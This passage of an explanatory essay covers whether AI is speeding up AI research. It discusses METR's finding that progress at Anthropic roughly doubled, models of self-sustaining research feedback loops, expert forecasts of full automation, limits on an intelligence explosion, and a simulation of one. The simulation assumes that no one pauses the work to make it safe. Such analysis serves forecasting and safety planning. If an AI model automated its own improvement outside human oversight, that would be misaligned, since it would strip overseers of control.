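The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a warning sign. According to Cotra, the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

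### Could something else explain the doubling?

nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration is the one that reasoning models brought OpenAI in 2024, arriving a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with the earlier acceleration, because they weren't yet good enough. If reinforcement learning had doubled the pace of the whole field and AI assistance had then doubled it again, the best models should now be improving at four times the original rate, but they aren't.

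This is a serious objection to the 80% estimate, though METR already allows for some of it by not crediting AI with most of the initial acceleration. The disagreement is about why progress has stayed fast. A boost from scaling up reinforcement learning should fade, so that explanation will look much weaker if Anthropic's progress remains this fast well into 2027 without faster growth in compute.

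Model size could also have contributed, since Mythos belongs to a new tier of models larger than Anthropic's Opus series. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic used more compute for Mythos Preview than its usual trend, in which case later models would return to a slower pace. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted METR's data and found that a one-off jump at Mythos fits quite well if the trend also becomes 1.63 times as steep. METR's analysis counts against a jump without a steeper trend, and 1.63 is still a large acceleration, within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

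### From twice as fast to superintelligence within a year

Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the evidence that Anthropic removed. She argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast.

Cotra first separates software from compute. Researchers mainly improve software, but the growth of effective compute also depends on chips, whose growth hasn't changed. If software and training compute used to contribute equally, software would need to improve three times as fast to double the growth rate of effective compute. If software contributed twice as much as compute, it would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and about how much of it comes from AI.

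Cotra next allows for the compute that experiments need. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and only labour has increased, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which is four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the company needs a growing amount of labour to maintain its new pace. With both effects included, she estimates that labour has to rise about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold with their internal models, though staff estimates have the weaknesses already described.

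She compares a tenfold uplift to researchers living through ten days for every day outside. This is much more useful than ten times as many researchers, since a larger team has to coordinate and duplicates some of its work. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up this much by hiring any number of people.

Her most dramatic conclusion is that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a laboratory now makes in six months the progress that used to take a year, and that each such step doubles its speed again. The next step takes three months, the one after that takes six weeks, and infinitely many steps fit into twelve months. If each step raises the speed by only 10%, infinitely many steps take five and a half years. If the laboratory stays at its new speed, it makes two years of progress every year.

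The hypothesis depends on whether AI progress keeps getting faster as the models improve. METR compared two periods and found that progress was faster in the second. This is evidence of one acceleration, but it doesn't show how much the next improvement in AI will speed up progress.

The model of Cunningham and colleagues shows why a doubled rate is compatible with a loop that can't sustain itself. Let G₀ be the growth that people and chips would produce without AI's help, and s the strength of the loop. AI then adds s times the total growth, G, so

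G = G₀ + sG, which gives G = G₀/(1 − s).

The same formula describes Fermi's reactor below the critical point. At s = 0.5, progress eventually becomes twice as fast as before and stays there. At s = 0.56, it becomes about 2.3 times as fast. Both figures assume that the company keeps adding people and chips at the usual rate. If it stopped, G₀ would be zero and progress would slow down. METR's result is therefore roughly what one would expect from a loop with half the strength it needs to sustain itself. It also fits the early stages of a much stronger loop, because progress has to double before it can become ten times as fast.

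A tenfold uplift in researchers' productivity can leave the loop below the threshold, because capability has also risen so much. As a very rough calculation, suppose AI made Anthropic's researchers 1.5 times as productive in October 2025 and ten times as productive a year later. dprkay puts the current trend in Anthropic's index at 29 points a year. If those points are comparable with Epoch AI's, each point raised productivity by about 7%, and the strength of the loop is about 0.43, or half that if labour is only half of research effort. Using a tenfold yearly gain in software efficiency would roughly double both figures.

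Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that he now expects AI to take over all AI research considerably sooner, because AI is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He has changed his mind less about whether progress would then keep accelerating.

Davidson divides the loop into stages. A moderate rise in capability produced a large rise in research labour, so he thinks the stage from capability to labour is much stronger than he had believed. The extra labour then sped up progress without faster growth in compute. This is evidence against the strictest views about compute bottlenecks, on which more labour would have achieved little, but a bottleneck could still appear later. It also doesn't show how much progress would depend on ever larger training runs. He thinks the last stage, from research effort to capability, is only slightly stronger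 than he had assumed. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should raise their estimate of this last stage by more, because some stage must be stronger than expected if progress has sped up.

Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but "still could go either way". That seems about right. He also expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, even if it never accelerates further, and he thinks society is unprepared for that.

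### What experts expect

Many forecasters underestimated how soon AI would speed up research. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) how likely the growth rate of effective compute was to triple by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster said 8%. By November 2026, the pace of progress at one company already appeared to have doubled. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

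Forecasts of full automation vary widely. Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives at least a 60% chance that AI research will need no human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he knows more than most about what its models can do but also has a stake in their success. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation by the same date a bit below 30%, up from about 15%. Both estimates predate METR's assessment. Since then Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, has extrapolated the trend in Anthropic's automation data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Trends like this can slow near the end if the last tasks are the hardest to automate.

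None of these numbers is the probability of an intelligence explosion. Lambert accepts that AI will do more and more of the research but expects friction to prevent a fast takeoff, while Tadepalli's simulations produced an explosion about half the time. If automation has an even chance of leading to an explosion, Clark's estimate implies about a 30% chance that research is automated by the end of 2028 and an explosion follows. Redwood Research's estimate implies about 15%.

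## How far redesign could go

Even if automated research sets off an explosion, it could be a small one, because the feedback loop can weaken as software improves. An acceleration that lasts for five doublings makes software 32 times as efficient, while one that lasts for forty makes it a trillion times as efficient. The two could look the same at the start. Cunningham and colleagues note that if AI capability has a hard ceiling, algorithmic efficiency could keep rising faster and faster while capability stayed flat.

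### Six ceilings

Ord distinguishes six limits that could stop the rise:

- Intelligence itself is limited. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game from a bad enough starting position, and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead.
- Intelligence may depend on resources. The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
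- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the computing that physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than some other kind of algorithm on the same chips.
- Training data leave out a lot, especially skills that people can't put into words and knowledge of particular situations.
- The first system in the series may have weaknesses that stop the ascent before any of the other limits apply.

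Ord doesn't say which of these limits would apply first. For present models, the most likely is training data, if that includes the problems models practise on. Developers are running short of new text, and reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Ord suggests that performance may plateau where there is no such check, even with unlimited effective compute. Models would then be far better than people at proofs and code but much closer to human level at choosing research directions. AI can raise this limit by running experiments to gather new data, but only as fast as the experiments go. A weakness that AIs pass on to their successors could limit progress even sooner, and nobody will know until an AI has tried to build several generations of successors.

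An intelligence explosion that ran out of good training data would produce a much less capable AI than one that stopped only at the limits of intelligence itself, though possibly still one far more capable than people. Ord notes that people discussing self-improvement sometimes tacitly assume it would continue to those limits, and then treat the resulting AI as omniscient or perfectly rational.

A ceiling may give little warning. To model one, Ord subtracts a term that starts out tiny, which turns exponential growth into

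dA/dt = kA − kA²/K,

where K is the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, A still grows at 99% of its original percentage rate. So if software started a billion times below K, it would grow almost as if there were no ceiling for the first seven of those nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

### A simulation of the explosion's size

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume the slowdown begins much earlier. Their simulation starts when a company deploys AI that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. From then on, the company gets no more chips, and nobody pauses to understand the work or make it safe.

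They count an improvement as one doubling of software if it helps research as much as doubling the number of AI researchers would. They estimate that software has recently doubled every three months on this measure and accounted for half of all AI progress. A year of ordinary progress, from software and compute together, therefore equals eight software doublings.

Automation first makes software progress faster by some multiple. After that, each doubling takes

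2^(q(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, where r is the return to software research and q is how many times the pace doubles if the number of AI researchers suddenly doubles. The simulation also lowers r by the same amount with every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limit of what software can do. Halfway to the limit, counted in doublings, r is half its starting value.

With every input at its median, these equations give about 4.4 years of ordinary progress in the first year. Changing one input at a time gives the following:

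| Input | Range (median) | First-year progress at the low end | At the high end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 (8) | 1.1 years | 6.7 years |
| Return to software research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 (1.2) | 1.0 years | 11 years |
| Distance to the limits, in years of ordinary progress | 6 to 16 (11) | 3.4 years | 5.2 years |
| Effect of more researchers on the pace, q | 0.15 to 0.6 (0.3) | 4.3 years | 4.5 years |

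The return to research makes the most difference, followed by the starting speed-up. At r = 3.6, the company uses up all 11 years' worth of possible improvement within the year.

Davidson and Houlden repeatedly drew all four inputs at random from their ranges. At least three years of progress took place within one year in 57% of the runs, and at least ten years of progress did in 18%. They conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times faster than it has been recently and might be more than 10 times faster, but wouldn't be 30 times faster without a new paradigm. For scale, three years separated GPT-2 from GPT-3.5, and about three more separated GPT-3.5 from o3.

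In a variant of the simulation where AI gradually speeds up research before full automation, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. Davidson and Houlden attribute the increase to the more favourable values they used for r and for the distance to the limits, which they chose because this variant starts from less advanced software.

### What drives the result

In the median case, very little of the 4.4 years comes from acceleration. Software supplies half of progress, so an eightfold software speed-up already gives four years of progress per year. Because r starts at 1.2 and keeps falling, it drops below 1 after about 15 doublings, just under five months in. By then the pace has risen by only a third, and afterwards it slows. This is technically a self-sustaining acceleration, but people would mostly notice the initial jump.

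If r stayed at 1.2 until software reached the limit, instead of falling, all 11 years of progress would take ten and a half months under the same equations. The assumption about how r declines therefore matters about as much as r itself, and Davidson and Houlden say it could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might worsen long before the limit if many of the remaining improvements need enormous experiments, or they might not worsen until software is within a factor of ten of it.

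The claim that progress won't be 30 times faster depends on a different input, the distance to the limits of improvement. In recent years effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so Davidson and Houlden treat each order of magnitude of improvement as a year of progress. Thirty years of progress would need 30 orders of magnitude, but they assume the limits are at most 16 away. Their simulation therefore can't produce 30 years of progress in one year, whatever the other inputs are. Anyone who thinks the limits might be much further away has no reason to accept that part of the conclusion.

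### How solid the estimates are

Davidson and Houlden based their estimate of the initial speed-up on surveys of AI researchers, which suggested 10-fold, 21-fold or 28-fold depending on the question, and on a simple economic model. In the model, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress 2.8-fold, and having them think 30 times as fast speeds it up another 5.5-fold, for a total of about 15-fold. They lowered their median estimate to 8-fold because earlier AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements. The best objection is that their model lets extra labour make up for scarce compute without limit. If labour and compute are complements, with a substitution parameter ρ of −0.4 and equal weights, even unlimited labour speeds up progress less than 6-fold, so an 8-fold speed-up would be impossible.

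Their r starts from the computer vision estimate, with adjustments similar to those behind Forethought's earlier range. The last adjustment lowers r from 1.7 to 1.2 because progress up to 2030 will have used up some of the room for improvement. The step most open to doubt doubles r to account for better capabilities, based on small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without that doubling, r would be about 0.6, and the first year would bring roughly two years of progress or less.

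Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the distance to the limits is the most speculative input. They estimate it in two parts, with human learning as the dividing point. A person's brain performs about 10^24 operations while growing up and learning a profession. If the first AI able to automate research takes 10^28 operations to train, and then matches a person when running on as much compute as a brain uses, its training is ten thousand times less efficient than a human upbringing. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this gap at two to six orders of magnitude.

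They then ask how much better than a brain a learning system could be, and multiply their guesses:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
| --- | --- |
| Enough training data for the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
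| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The products range from about 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lowered the upper end to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the two parts gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

The estimate in the table's first row has the widest range and the weakest basis. It counts the brain's roughly 10^14 synapses as parameters, and 30 years of experience at one observation a second as about a billion pieces of training data. Under the Chinchilla results, a model that size should train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is two million times more data than the brain gets in this estimate. The Chinchilla formula gives a reducible loss of about 1.25 for the brain's figures, nearly all of it from too little data. A model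 with parameters and data in the right proportion could match that loss with about 30,000 times less compute.

But the calculation also implies that a brain uses about as much training compute as Chinchilla did and has five times Chinchilla's reducible loss. People can do AI research, which Chinchilla couldn't, so the formula evidently doesn't describe brains. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may follow very different scaling laws. If so, the estimate in this row could be far too high, and there is no obvious way to correct it.

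Newer evidence may also lower the first part of the estimate, the gap to human learning. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations each to train. If the first fully automated researcher takes about that many, the gap is two orders of magnitude instead of four. The total would then be 6 to 12 orders of magnitude, because developers would have used up some of the room for improvement before the explosion began.

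There is little historical evidence about gains this large. The biggest gain that Davidson and Houlden found in Epoch AI's records was a hundredfold improvement in three years, for matching GPT-2. But they also think some of the gains in the table could exceed their upper estimates. The range should probably be wider at both ends, which would make a quick fizzle and a very large explosion each more likely than in the simulation.

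### Letting chips into the loop

A company that has run out of ways to improve its software can still get better chips, or more of them. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how far software, chip quality and chip quantity could each improve. Its estimate for software is about 12 orders of magnitude. This is partly based on the assumption that GPT-6 would take 10^29 operations to train, which now looks much too high for a leading model of that generation.

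For chip technology the argument starts from physics. Erasing a bit of information costs a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, so a joule can pay for at most 3 × 10^20 erasures. At about ten erasures per arithmetic operation, the best conventional chip could do 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips manage about 10^13, which leaves a little over six orders of magnitude. Only about two of those, a 200-fold gain, seem possible with the present kind of chip. (Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go further.)

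Producing more chips could increase effective compute by about five orders of magnitude on Earth. AI chips use 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought guesses that this share could rise a hundredfold, while solar power could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Capturing all of the Sun's output would add another nine orders of magnitude. With all three sources of improvement, effective compute could grow by about 23 orders of magnitude on Earth, roughly twice as many as from software alone.

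The loops through chips are slower, but they can still determine whether progress accelerates. The number of AI researchers a company can run is its software efficiency multiplied by its compute. Suppose r is 0.6 for software, so that doubling cumulative research brings only 0.6 of a doubling in efficiency, and research on chips has the same return. With only the software loop, doubling the research makes the AI workforce 1.5 times as large. Research gets harder as it accumulates, and the workforce would have to double to keep up, so progress slows. The same happens with only the chip loop. With both loops, doubling the research in each field brings 1.2 doublings of the workforce, or 2.3 times as many researchers. That is more than the twofold growth needed, so progress accelerates.

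In this simplified case, the sum of the two returns has to exceed 1. Davidson and colleagues work out the general condition for a network of research fields in which discoveries in one field make research in the others more productive. They also include an economic feedback loop alongside this technological one, where higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if all the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is. This is why their simulation can reach a singularity with so little automation outside software. Revenue can also ease bottlenecks that more AI labour can't, because it can fund compute for experiments and people to create data.

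The sum does not measure speed. If the software loop can't sustain itself, continued software progress depends on growth in compute. At r = 0.6, software efficiency settles at one and a half doublings for each doubling of compute, since 0.6 × (1.5 + 1) is 1.5. With compute growing 3.3-fold a year, software efficiency would grow about sixfold a year. At r = 0.8, the ratio rises to four, and efficiency would grow more than a hundredfold a year. Both figures leave out experimental compute and any ceiling, but they show that a fully automated laboratory could make very fast progress with r below 1, as long as new chips kept arriving.

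AI could speed up some steps in those deliveries sooner than others. A better chip design can go into an existing factory, whereas a new manufacturing process needs new machines, and more factories need construction and power. *The industrial explosion* tentatively estimates that, with today's physical technology and plenty of AI labour, robots able to build more robots might double in number in about a year. Chip production that doubled at that rate would take about 18 years to grow 300,000-fold, though better robot designs could shorten this. A software explosion that stalled within months could therefore resume years later, as the new factories opened.
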